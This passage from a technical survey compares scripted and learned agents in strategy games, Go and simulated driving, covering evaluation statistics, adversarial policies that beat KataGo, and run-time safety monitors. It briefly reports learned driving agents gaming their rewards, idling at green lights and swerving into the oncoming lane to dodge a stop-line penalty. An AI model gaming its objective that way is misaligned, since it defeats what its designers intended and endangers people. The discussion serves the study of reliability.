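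The fixed commands did about as well as the strategist against every opponent, so changing strategy to suit the opponent does not explain the improvement. The strategist also hardly varied its choices. It opened every game with STABILIZE, LIGHT, DEFENSE and ECON_ONLY, usually changed the economy command to GROW after 360 to 460 steps, and never changed the posture. It regularly changed the army command only against CoacAI, switching to RANGED in all 100 games.

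Another experiment measured how much any strategist could gain on this map. The best single combination, GROW with LIGHT, scored 0.921 on average over twelve opponents. Choosing the best combination for each opponent raised this to 0.954, and most of the difference came from CoacAI. This small gain was partly luck, because the best of 18 combinations in a small sample tends to look better than it is. When the researchers chose combinations using half of the games and scored them on the other half, the gain disappeared.

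Leenders and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from an executor trained with commands and given a good combination. The results under fixed army commands make this more specific:

| Opponent | LIGHT | HEAVY | RANGED |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISocketAI | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| ObiBotKenobi | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| CoacAI | 0.73 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Against ObiBotKenobi, the conventional agent, using mostly ranged units, did much better than the commanded executor did when told to train ranged units. The executor was therefore not better with every kind of army. Much of its advantage seems to depend on light units, a strategy the conventional agent did not settle on against this opponent.

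The commanded agent may have benefited from a separate output that determines which military unit a barracks trains. Hand-written adjustments to this output favour the type named in the command, and extra training pushes it in the same direction. The conventional agent had none of this, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of practising under commands. The comparison also rests on a single training run of each agent.

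### Commands that changed nothing

By the end of training, all sixteen commands had success rates between 0.75 and 1.00, close to or above the target. But a high success rate does not show that a command has any effect, because the executor might have done the same thing without it. Leenders and colleagues therefore ran an intervention test, in which they changed one command and compared the results.

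They froze the executor, removed the strategist and started every game with the same commands. Between steps 250 and 900, once the agent had a base, a barracks, four workers and a soldier, they issued either a reference set of commands (HOLD, LIGHT, DEFENSE and ECON_ONLY) or a set that differed from it in one slot. The table compares what happened over roughly the next 300 steps in 134 games against CoacAI, Droplet and ObiBotKenobi.

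| Command | Success rate in training | What the researchers measured | Reference | With the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GROW | 0.82 | new workers | 0.91 | 2.23 |
| HEAVY | 0.75 | heavy units among new soldiers | 0% | 100% |
| RANGED | 0.80 | ranged units among new soldiers | 0% | 100% |
| OFFENSE | 0.79 | army's position, from its own base (0) to the enemy's (1) | 0.469 | 0.463 |
| HARASS | 0.79 | workers in the enemy's half | 10.9% | 8.8% |

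The OFFENSE command did not move the army forward, and the HARASS command did not send more workers into enemy territory. HEAVY had the lowest success rate of all sixteen commands, but it completely changed the army. Against CoacAI, the agent won all eight games under the reference commands and lost all eight after HEAVY replaced LIGHT.

The evidence is cleanest for CoacAI, because each pair of games was identical until the intervention. Droplet and ObiBotKenobi act partly at random from the start, so nearly all of their pairs had already diverged by then.

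An executor can meet a command's target without responding to the command if it receives the command mainly when the target is easy to meet. The strategist can issue OFFENSE only once an army exists. When the researchers set up positions with six soldiers, the executor passed the OFFENSE test in all eight attempts, but the army advanced just as far under every other posture command. In the games against CoacAI, where the command came soon after the opening, the executor failed the test all eight times. DEFENSE and ECON_ONLY describe what the executor does anyway when it plays to win, so it can pass their tests without obeying the commands.

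The strategist can also make the problem harder to notice. A command that changes nothing wins no more often than the default, so training does little to favor it. Late in training, OFFENSE appeared in only 3% of the plans against CoacAI, leaving few chances to correct its weight. Leenders and colleagues propose measuring obedience during training with paired games like these, so that a command counts as successful only if it makes a difference.

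If an instruction in a script directly calls the code that carries it out, there is no gap between the instruction and its effect. When TMA's controller selects its military rush, the rush code takes over on that step. The script may still lose, but a programmer doesn't need an experiment to find out whether the controller's choice affects what the units do.

### Language models with written plans

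A general-purpose language model can act as the strategist without training on the game. It can read a description of the position and propose a plan, but it may order impossible actions or forget the plan by its next decision. Qi, Ni and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Memory-Augmented State Machine Prompting* by writing a state machine into the model's instructions. A state machine is a set of modes, such as attacking and defending, with rules for moving between them. Game developers have long used state machines in scripted opponents.

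In this version, the rules are ordinary sentences, and the model decides whether their conditions hold. After each decision, the program stores the current tactic and preferred unit type and includes them in the next request to the model. In one game, the agent attacked after gaining an advantage, kept attacking while the battle went well, and retreated when enemy reinforcements arrived. Hand-written automation also handled some of the building and unit control.

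The agent, using the DeepSeek-V3 model on a small StarCraft II map, won 80% of its games against the built-in AI at level 6 and 60% at level 7. The baseline agent, which lacked the state machine and the memory, won none at level 7. Qi and colleagues report the baseline's win rate at level 6 as 8% in one place and 0% in another, and they don't state the number of games. If there were only ten games at level 7, six wins would be compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Qi and colleagues call level 7 the hardest built-in opponent, but the game also has cheating levels, which TStarBots had beaten seven years earlier.

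Language models also respond slowly. *STRATA* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in the strategy game Red Alert among three agents that run independently. One sets the overall strategy, another handles construction and production, and a third controls combat. While one waits for its model to respond, the others continue, and its last instructions stay in force.

After each game, a fourth agent reviews the record and proposes lessons, which it checks against later games. Lessons that pass this check become short "experience cards" that the strategist can consult. The system learned different long-term lessons from playing two scripted styles of opponent, Rush AI and Turtle AI. The cards are easier to read than a network's parameters, but like a trained policy, they depend on which opponents the agent has faced.

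## Testing whether a learned policy is reliable

Suppose a policy wins 99% of its games against each of nine opponents and 20% against a tenth. Its average win rate is

$$\frac{9 \times 0.99 + 0.20}{10} \approx 0.91$$

A high average win rate doesn't rule out frequent losses to one opponent. RAISocketAI's self-play version had an average win rate of 91%, but it won only 20% of its games against CoacAI.

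The average win rate also depends on which opponents are in the test. If the developer adds ten more opponents that the policy beats 99% of the time, the average rises to 95% although the policy has not changed. Huang and colleagues used a test pool of 13 bots. Two of these, Random and PassiveAI, served mainly for testing, and a third, RandomBiasedAI, came tenth in the 2020 competition. An agent that beat only these three would average 23%.

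| Measure | Question it answers | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | How often does the policy win against this particular field? | 91% |
| Worst match-up | How does it do against the most difficult opponent in the field? | 20% |
| Estimated exploitability | How badly does it lose to the best opponent anyone has found or built to beat it? | at least 0.3 |

The average result across opponents is the right measure for a round-robin tournament if the test opponents resemble the tournament's field. The worst match-up matters more when a single bad opponent could do a lot of damage. Exploitability, which is how badly the policy does against an opponent designed to beat it, matters when somebody may study the policy before playing it.

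Small samples make the worst match-up look worse than it is. If a policy's true win rate is 90% against each of ten opponents and it plays 20 games against each, there is about a 75% chance that its lowest measured win rate will be 80% or less. A developer can check whether the weakness is real by running new games against that opponent.

### Fair comparisons between scripts and learned agents

A test against training opponents partly measures how well the policy has learned their habits, so a fair test includes opponents and maps held out of training. Leenders and colleagues identified which opponents were held out, but played all the games on a training map. Huang and colleagues' GridNet agent did well on the map it trained on but lost every game on two others of the same size. An opponent is also no longer held out once the developer uses results against it to decide what to change.

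Agents should be tested from both starting positions, because they play from both in competitions. Huang and colleagues tested theirs from only one corner, and rotating the map makes up for this only if the map is symmetric. Scripts need this check too, since on one map, testing CoacAI against WorkerRush from a single side would have given a win rate of either 0% or 100%, depending on the side.

Results also vary between training runs. Huang and colleagues tested the best of four runs, which is a sensible way to choose an agent for a tournament but overstates how good a typical run is. If run quality is normally distributed, the best of four is on average about one standard deviation above the mean. For a method whose runs average 75% with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the best agent would score around 85%. Leenders and colleagues trained each method only once, so their results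 cannot be used to measure this spread.

Decision time affects scripted and learned agents differently, because most scripts decide almost instantly. The Planet Wars contest at CoG in 2025 allowed 50 milliseconds per decision. According to planet-wars-rts' *IEEE CoG 2025 Specifics*, an agent could take longer, but the game carried on and its order was then based on outdated information. In microRTS, a late decision can forfeit the game, so the same slow network could do tolerably well in one contest and badly in the other. Equal time limits don't make a comparison fair if the computers differ, as RAISocketAI's few disastrous tournament jobs suggest. Timing can also disadvantage a script, as it did Replicator in CodeCraft.

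Tuning effort is the hardest condition to equalise. Huang and colleagues ran every bot with its competition settings, which avoids weakening a script by accident. They left out other past entries that were outdated or hard to set up. The scripts that researchers still use have been selected over years. CoacAI, Mayari and TMA each finished ahead of many other entries, and hardly anyone now tests against the scripts they beat. A new learned agent that loses to Mayari has therefore lost to the best of many programmers' work rather than to a typical script.

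Learned agents go through selection too, since developers discard failed runs, reward functions and network designs. A comparison would be fairer if the developers on both sides reported their working hours and computing, and had the same number of chances to revise their agent after seeing the other one. RAISocketAI's developers had no chance to revise it after seeing LISS.

### Why a single rating can mislead

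The Planet Wars organisers planned to rank the CoG entries with TrueSkill, a rating system that estimates each player's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate, and updates both after each game. They found the ratings unstable and often inconsistent with head-to-head results and average win rates, so they ranked the agents by average win rate and checked the order against the head-to-head results.

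The organisers do not explain the instability. It may arise because a single number cannot represent non-transitive strategies. The rusher, the economy player and the defender in the self-play example should all receive the same rating, which wrongly implies that every pairing is even. A system that updates after each game may then raise or lower a player's rating depending on whom it played last. The Bradley–Terry strengths that Leenders and colleagues calculated do not depend on the order of the games, but they also give each player only one number.

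An average win rate can be misleading if some agents face easier opponents than others. Planet-wars-rts explains that the contest paired agents at random, so an agent could meet weak opponents more often than its rivals did. A full table of head-to-head results avoids this problem because readers can calculate any average from it and see each bad match-up.

### How many games are enough

A policy that wins 95 of 100 games could plausibly have a true win rate anywhere from 88.7% to 98.4%, the 95% interval given by a standard method, Clopper–Pearson. If the true rate were 88.7%, the policy would win 95 or more games in only 2.5% of such tests, and if it were 98.4%, the policy would win 95 or fewer in only 2.5%. Leenders and colleagues found no significant difference between their two agents' results against TMA, 100 wins and 95.

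Where a loss is costly, a developer may want to show that losses are rare. If the true loss rate is $p$, the chance of playing $n$ games without a loss is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the loss rate is under 1%, the developer needs this chance to be no more than 5% at $p = 0.01$:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a policy loses fewer than 1% of its games takes 299 games without a loss, or 473 games if it loses one. Showing that it loses fewer than 0.1% takes about 3,000 games without a loss. The 100 straight wins over TMA are only enough to show a loss rate under 3%.

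These figures apply to further games between the same two frozen agents on the same map and side. If both players always repeated their moves, 300 games would provide no more evidence than one. The 100 wins over TMA followed only six distinct courses, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if TMA's programmer changed one rule.

Playing more games doesn't show how a policy would do against an opponent left out of the test. If the developer in the opening example had tested the policy only against the nine easy opponents, with 300 games each, and it had won 99% of them, the confidence interval would run from about 98.5% to 99.3%. The policy would still lose 80% of its games to the tenth opponent. Drawing opponents at random from a population, such as all the bots ever entered in a competition, would allow a statistical claim about that population, but the claim wouldn't cover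 a rival who chooses a bot in order to win.

### Training an opponent to find the weakness

Instead of collecting opponents to test a policy, researchers can train one for the purpose. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) did this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* with KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo learned by self-play and chooses its moves with a neural network and tree search, much like AlphaZero.

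The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its parameters. They call the agent under attack the victim and the agent they trained the adversary. Training went as follows:

1. The adversary starts with a random network and plays against a frozen, early version of KataGo.
2. The program trains the adversary only on its own moves, because it should learn to exploit KataGo rather than to play like it.
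3. When the adversary searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. Once the adversary wins often enough, a later version of KataGo takes over as the victim, and then one that searches more.

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The game ends when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo used, an area that still contains enemy stones earns no points.

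Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule that stops KataGo from passing when a pass could still change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. The patched version was only slightly weaker than the original, winning 46% of its games against it.

They trained a second adversary against the patched program, this time with about 14% of KataGo's training budget. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. The table gives its results against the original KataGo. Visits measure how much KataGo searches before each move, and with 4,096 it is already much stronger than the best human players.

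| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The last figure comes from only 50 games, so its interval runs from about 58% to 84%. The result at 4,096 visits means that KataGo's exploitability is at least about 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5.

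The adversary is otherwise a poor player and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by exploiting one flaw in KataGo's play. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops only one move before KataGo loses the ring.

One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. He also beat Leela Zero, another superhuman program. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero without having trained against it. An attacker can therefore find a weakness in a program they can inspect and try it on one they can't.

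KataGo had been public since 2019, and many Go players, including professionals, used it to practise and to analyse games. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Years of use had not revealed them because hardly anyone plays that way in an ordinary game.

### Three defences and how they failed

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of self-play games started from positions where the ring attack was already under way. The adversary's win rate fell until it lost all 50 games against one new version searching only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new versions, and it won 47% of its games against KataGo searching 4,096 visits per move.

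Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. In the second, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly.

| Defence | Against earlier attacks | Against adversaries trained to beat it |
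|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | adversary wins 0% | up to 92% with a ring attack, 91% with a new kind of attack |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | adversaries win a few per cent | 81% at 512 visits, 42% at 65,536 visits (two different adversaries) |
| Vision transformer | adversary wins 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The new kind of attack leads KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. KataGo needs to capture one stone in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the capture. The other successful attacks all used rings of stones, which varied in shape and surroundings. Human players find these variants about equally easy to handle, but the networks had not learned a defence that covered them all.

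Retraining the ring adversary took 8% of the computing used to train the first defence, and the adversary that won 81% of its games against the second defence took less than 5% of the computing used to train that one. Within the nine rounds, however, the attacks used 18 times as much computing as the defences. A defender can learn to stop an attack fairly quickly once it has examples, but finding the next attack before somebody else does takes much more computing.

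The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. The adversary that won 81% at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, whereas the original attack had quickly carried over to higher visit counts. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually close the gap.

Later work has produced improvements but no reliable defence. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports 720 games for each of two networks against the ring adversary, with 30 games from each of 24 openings. The attack succeeded less often against a network combining convolutional and transformer layers than against a purely convolutional one. Both faced a fixed adversary, so the test does not show how the combined network would do against an adversary trained to beat it. Vision transformers had also resisted the original attack fairly well before Tseng and colleagues adapted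 it. KataGo's *Extra Networks* download page describes training to fix blind spots as still under way in 2025.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but the same kind of test has also succeeded in Street Fighter, a fighting game that is faster than Go and closer to RTS play. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Street Fighter agents trained by two-player methods, such as leagues, were generally harder to exploit than one trained with ordinary single-player PPO. Even so, a PPO agent trained as an exploiter eventually won more than half its games against the agents from every method tested. This suggests that a league reduces exploitability without removing it.

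### When a search finds nothing

An adversary that wins proves that the particular policy it beat can be exploited. Other people can replay the games, and the win rate gives a lower bound on exploitability that no later result can reduce. A search that finds no winning adversary is much weaker evidence that a policy is reliable, because the search may have missed one.

In the nine-round experiment, the adversaries from the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds did rather poorly against the defenders they had trained to beat. The ninth adversary, which trained for longer, beat every defender, even when the defenders searched a great deal. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had become stuck on inferior strategies. A developer who had tested only with those adversaries might have wrongly concluded that the defenders were safe.

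The starting point of the search for an adversary also matters. One adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, while another won 42% at 65,536 visits against the same defender. If the researchers had trained only the first, more search would have looked like a nearly complete defence.

A report of a failed search for an adversary that beats the policy needs to state the computing used, the adversary's starting point and its access to the policy. It can then support a limited claim, for example that an attacker with 500 GPU-days and this method probably won't succeed. The claim is stronger if several different searches fail. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for game situations in which a policy does badly and keeps a varied collection of them, without training an opponent. This is faster than training an adversary and may find different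 faults, although a bad situation only matters if an opponent can bring it about.

### Reading and attacking a script

Scripts also do badly on this test. After training against TMA and Mayari, Leenders and colleagues' conventional agent won every test game against both on the map and side tested. A trained opponent can therefore beat a leading script at least as thoroughly as the Go adversary beat KataGo.

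A programmer can look for weaknesses in a script by reading it as well as by playing games. WorkerRush's rules, for instance, plainly include no defence. Reading can miss weaknesses too, particularly in a longer program such as TMA, whose parts interact. But a learned policy has no rules to read, and only an experiment revealed that the OFFENSE command had no effect.

Reading a program's code can sometimes also show that a particular failure is impossible. Wang and colleagues' rule about passing works against every opponent, including untested ones, because the program checks it before each pass. Training on ring positions only made KataGo less likely to lose to the rings it had trained on. But the passing rule prevents only losses from passing too early, and KataGo with this rule still lost nearly every game to the next adversary.

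Hand-written attacks can also exploit learned policies. Wang and colleagues tried several simple ones against KataGo, and one, called Edge, won almost half its games as white against the version without the rule about passing. None worked well against the version with that rule. A programmer who already suspects a weakness can test for it this way in an afternoon, but it took a trained adversary to find the ring attack.

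## What the game results imply for driving, flight and other costly settings

A learned policy can win nearly all its test games and still lose badly to an opponent or on a map that its training left out. This suggests a wider lesson. Where a failure is costly, a good average record is not enough to justify relying on a learned policy, because the policy may fail in a rare or hostile situation. The lesson applies outside games only if several things are true:

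- The system will meet situations that were rare or absent in its training.
- It will handle some of them badly, not just differently from a person.
- Nothing else, such as a human driver or a separate safety program, will correct the mistake in time.

Anyone who prefers hand-written rules for this reason also needs grounds for thinking that the rules would do better in the same situations.

RTS games differ from driving and flight in ways that affect all of this.

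| | RTS games | Driving and flight |
|---|---|---|
| Other players | want the agent to lose and may study it beforehand | mostly want to avoid a collision too, except in war or a deliberate attack |
| A failed attempt | costs one game | may cost lives |
| Simulator | often the game itself | an approximation of vehicles, sensors and people |
| Rules and goal | fixed, with a clear winner | partly a matter of judgement, since safety, progress and comfort compete |

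Games are harder than ordinary traffic because opponents are hostile, but they are easier to train for because agents can retry easily and the simulators are exact. A policy's loss rate in microRTS therefore can't be converted into a crash rate. However, researchers have directly compared hand-written rules with learned policies in simulated driving.

### Rules against imitation in 2023

In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues compared planners, the programs that decide where a self-driving car goes next. They used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded traffic. It gives the planner a detailed map and the exact positions of nearby objects, so sensor errors don't affect the comparison. Their test set, Val14, contains 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds each.

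nuPlan tests planners in two ways. In an open-loop test, the recording simply plays, and the planner earns points for predicting where the human driver went over the next eight seconds. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives, so its mistakes affect the situations it meets next. The other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements (non-reactive traffic) or respond to the planner's car (reactive traffic). A closed-loop score combines progress, comfort, speed and distance from danger, and a collision usually reduces the score for that scenario to zero.

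The simplest planner in the comparison was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule more than twenty years old for following the vehicle ahead. It sets the car's acceleration to

$$a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^2$$

where $a$ is the highest acceleration allowed, $v$ the speed, $v_0$ the target speed, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead and $s^*$ the safety margin. Suppose $a$ is 1 m/s², $\delta$ is 4 and the car is travelling at half its target speed. It accelerates at about 0.7 m/s² when the gap is twice the margin, roughly holds its speed when the two are equal, and brakes at about 3 m/s² when the gap is half the margin.

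Dauner and colleagues extended this rule into a planner called PDM-Closed. It combines five target speeds with three positions in the lane, simulates the resulting 15 options for four seconds and picks the best. In the simulation, all other road users keep their current speed and direction. If the best option still leads to a collision within two seconds, the planner brakes. IDM alone is like a scripted agent in an RTS game, while PDM-Closed is closer to a search-based agent such as Puppet Search, which also simulates a few scripts before choosing one.

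| Planner | Method | Closed loop, non-reactive | Closed loop, reactive | Open loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | learned from human driving | 53 | 50 | 82 |
| GC-PGP | learned from human driving | 59 | 55 | 83 |
| PlanCNN | learned from human driving | 73 | 72 | 64 |
| PDM-Open | learned, without seeing other vehicles | 50 | 54 | 86 |
| IDM | rules | 76 | 77 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed | rules and simulation | 93 | 92 | 42 |

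Even IDM drove better than the best learned planner, although it was the worst at predicting the human driver. PDM-Open had the best open-loop score even though it received no information about other road users. In closed-loop tests, its small errors accumulated, and in one example it left the road.

An early hybrid of PDM-Closed and GC-PGP won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams. The final hybrid came too late for the contest's leaderboard. Its learned network adjusts only the part of the planned path more than two seconds ahead, which the simulator's controller does not use. The network raised the open-loop score from 42 to 84 without changing how the car drove. When Dauner and colleagues let it adjust the whole path, the reactive closed-loop score fell from 92 to 58.

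These results were a serious problem for planners that copy human driving. Like the microRTS network cloned from Mayari, these planners had learned from someone else's decisions and had little practice recovering from their own mistakes. But none of the learned planners in the table had trained by self-play or driving for reward, so the comparison did not test reinforcement learning.

The benchmark also suited PDM-Closed, whose scoring function closely resembles nuPlan's. PDM-Closed never changes lanes, and *Prediction-Driven Motion Planning* (2025) points out that planners can often score highly on nuPlan without doing so. Dauner and colleagues had not tested their planner in unfamiliar towns.

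### Reinforcement learning since 2025

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) presents a driving policy trained without human data. According to the abstract, its simulator, Gigaflow, can generate 42 years of driving experience per hour on one computer with eight GPUs, and the policy trained on 1.6 billion kilometres. The same policy beat the previous best results on nuPlan and two other driving benchmarks, which came from specialist systems each trained for one benchmark.

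Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained a planner with PPO and a much simpler reward than earlier projects had used:

$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_{i,t} - T$$

Here $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route completed in that step. The factors $p_{i,t}$ fall below 1 for minor violations such as speeding. A collision ends the drive and adds the penalty $T$. Route completion can't total more than 100%, so the agent can't collect reward indefinitely by waiting. Some agents trained with an older reward had learned to do this at green lights.

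Two other papers report Val14 results. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) implements sixteen hand-written planners from textbook methods. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that chooses at each step between PDM-Closed and FlowDrive*, which adds hand-written processing to a learned network. The table combines their figures with those of Jaeger and colleagues.

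| Planner | Kind | Non-reactive | Reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 89.6 | 82.7 |
| Look's best on Val14 | hand-written | 90.0 | 90.4 |
| CaRL | reinforcement learning | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| PDM-Closed | hand-written | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| Gigaflow | self-play | not reported | 93.8 |
| Mosaic | hand-written and learned | 95.6 | 94.2 |

In 2023, PDM-Closed led learned planners by about twenty points. That lead has gone, and the remaining gaps are too small to settle which approach is better. Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured CaRL at 93.9 and 93.1 on the same benchmark in *Shift & Drift*, which would put it slightly ahead of PDM-Closed instead of slightly behind.

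On CARLA, a simulator with artificial towns, Jaeger and colleagues found that a rule-based planner, PDM-Lite, still led the learned planner CaRL by 73 points to 64. But PDM-Lite is told in advance which type of dangerous scenario is coming, information no car on a real road would have. On nuPlan, CaRL makes a decision in 14 milliseconds, while the rule-based PDM-Closed needs 104 because it simulates its options. Scripts have an advantage in decision time in microRTS, but not every hand-written program does.

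Success with self-play has been hard to repeat. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed Gigaflow's general approach using a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to run a real car. Their two models scored between 17 and 30 on three CARLA benchmarks where Gigaflow had scored between 92 and 99. Some of the failures occurred in tight turns, which the researchers think were unlike those in training.

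Sisask and colleagues also watched recordings of 110 red-light violations by one model. They attribute about 84% to a difference between the two simulators' definitions of running a red light. In the rest, the car used the oncoming lane to drive around the stop line, because the training penalty applied only to crossing the line. The experiment shows that a developer can't assume a policy trained in a similar way to Gigaflow's will be equally reliable. It doesn't refute the original result, because the models were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and had not trained on CARLA maps.

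Training on a wider variety of roads can greatly reduce collisions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained by self-play on ten maps caused collisions in 42.8% of tests among IDM-controlled traffic. The rate fell to 5.8% with 1,000 maps and 3.2% with 10,000. With 50,000 maps it was 3.8%, so the last fivefold increase brought no clear improvement on this measure.

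### Unfamiliar cities and imprecise controls

Canevaro and colleagues tested planners outside the conditions in which their developers had trained or tuned them. They converted drone recordings from Munich, Stuttgart, Sindelfingen, Berlin and San Francisco into 1,182 nuPlan scenarios, with far more pedestrians and cyclists than usual. In a separate test, they added random errors to the car's acceleration and steering. One type of error lasted about half a second at a time, like a gust of wind.

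The table gives results in non-reactive traffic. Progress is measured against the recorded human driver, and the last column uses the strongest persistent errors.

| Planner | Val14 score | Score in new cities | Scenarios there without an at-fault collision | Progress there | Val14 score with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 48.1 | 89% | 50% | 70.5 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 84.3 | 34.0 | 86% | 36% | 42.7 |
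| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 89.9 | 37.5 | 79% | 49% | 52.9 |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 93.9 | 72.6 | 89% | 83% | 87.1 |

All the planners did worse in the new cities, but the score of CaRL, the one trained by reinforcement learning, fell the least. PDM-Closed avoided at-fault collisions as often as CaRL but lost most of its points by making too little progress, because its rules were too rigid for streets full of pedestrians.

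CaRL also performed best with imprecise controls. Canevaro and colleagues suggest that random exploration during training taught it to recover from unintended positions. PDM-Closed, a hand-written program, simulates its options on the assumption that the car will carry out commands accurately, and the failure of that assumption may explain its larger drop in performance.

The ranking depends on how much weight safety gets. In reactive traffic, PDM-Closed completed 90% of the new scenarios without an at-fault collision and CaRL only 84%, although CaRL's overall score was about twenty points higher. On these figures, someone who cared only about collisions would choose PDM-Closed. But a replay of the recorded human drivers avoided at-fault collisions in only 78% of the scenarios, although those drivers had none in the original traffic, so some of the collisions must come from the simulated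 traffic.

The study included only one rule-based planner and one trained by reinforcement learning. *RAD-LAD* (2026) argues that benchmarks of rare situations partly reflect the design limits of the rule-based planner PDM-Closed, and presents a newer rule-based planner that does significantly better. The study's results still give good reason to doubt that rules are always safer in unfamiliar places, but one planner is a poor basis for judging rule-based planning as a whole.

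### Cars that steer at the planner

A real car also has to work out where everything is. Look tested hand-written planners under this condition using UniAD, a learned driving system whose networks detect objects in camera images, forecast their movements and then plan a path. Look kept UniAD's detections and forecasts but replaced its path planning with the textbook planners. The tests used HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic images from recorded drives and adds extra cars.

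Nine of the sixteen textbook planners scored higher than UniAD's own planner, and seven scored lower. The best one searches for a path around obstacles and then optimises the car's motion along it. It raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100 and hit standing cars in 13 of 80 scenarios, compared with 31 for UniAD's planner. Look had not tuned any of the textbook planners for HUGSIM.

UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the best textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so better planning could have prevented the crash. In another 131 of the 182, both planners hit a car, and either the perception or the planning may have been at fault.

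In the scenarios closest to facing a hostile opponent, another car steers at the planner's car. Here the textbook planner scored 12.9 and UniAD's planner 13.9, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty. The textbook planner checks its path against UniAD's forecasts, which do not show the other car turning towards it. Its explicit rules for avoiding collisions did not help when the forecasts were wrong, and its caution made some outcomes worse, because it was hit where UniAD's planner, which drove faster, got past before the other car arrived.

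A policy trained by self-play may not have encountered the way ordinary people drive. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that such a policy may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. Human data may help. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* reports that adding 30 minutes of human driving reduced at-fault collisions from 28.9% to 16.8% for policies trained on 100 maps. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that self-play driving can transfer to real-world observations after light adaptation of the perception system. Benchmarks of this transfer cover the change from simulated to real images, but they do not show how other drivers would respond to the car in daily traffic.

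### Scripts as a safety test in a wargame

Military simulations, like real-time strategy games, have an opponent that is trying to win. In Atlatl, a wargame developed at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, two sides take turns moving units on a hexagonal grid, and combat involves no chance. In the version described in *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* (2024), players score by destroying enemy units, preserving their own and holding urban areas.

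Atlatl comes with many scripted players, and *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning* (2025) uses 16 of them to check learned policies. The aim is a security policy, which guarantees a certain result against every opponent. If $R(\pi, \sigma)$ is the reward when policy $\pi$ plays opponent $\sigma$, the best possible guarantee is

$$V = \max_\pi \min_\sigma R(\pi, \sigma)$$

Q-learning estimates the reward a player can expect from each action, assuming good play by both sides. This estimate is supposed to be a guaranteed minimum, so the guarantee is false if the player gets less against any opponent. The red side's policy got less than its estimate against some of the 16 scripts, but the blue side's policy did not.

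The red side's failure reveals a fault that did not show up in its own estimates. The blue side's success is weaker evidence, because it covers only 16 known opponents. The researchers' method can also direct exploration towards situations that help a policy withstand a chosen list of scripts. This uses limited computing well, but the choice of scripts matters for the same reason as the choice of training opponents in microRTS.

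Other Atlatl researchers have combined the two kinds of agent. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (2025) describes a learned manager that directs scripted units, the same division of work as in CherryPi. Atlatl is deliberately simple so that researchers can run experiments quickly. A method that succeeds in it has therefore passed only a first test, which doesn't justify relying on an agent in combat.

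### A simple controller in reserve

Run-time assurance limits the damage a learned policy can do, even if nobody understands how the policy works. A monitor checks each action the policy proposes, and a simpler controller takes over if the action could lead to a state from which safety is no longer certain.

Let $S$ be a set of safe states from which the backup controller can always keep the system inside $S$. The switching rule is then

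$$u_t = \begin{cases} u_t^{\text{learned}} & \text{if every possible next state is in } S \\ u_t^{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

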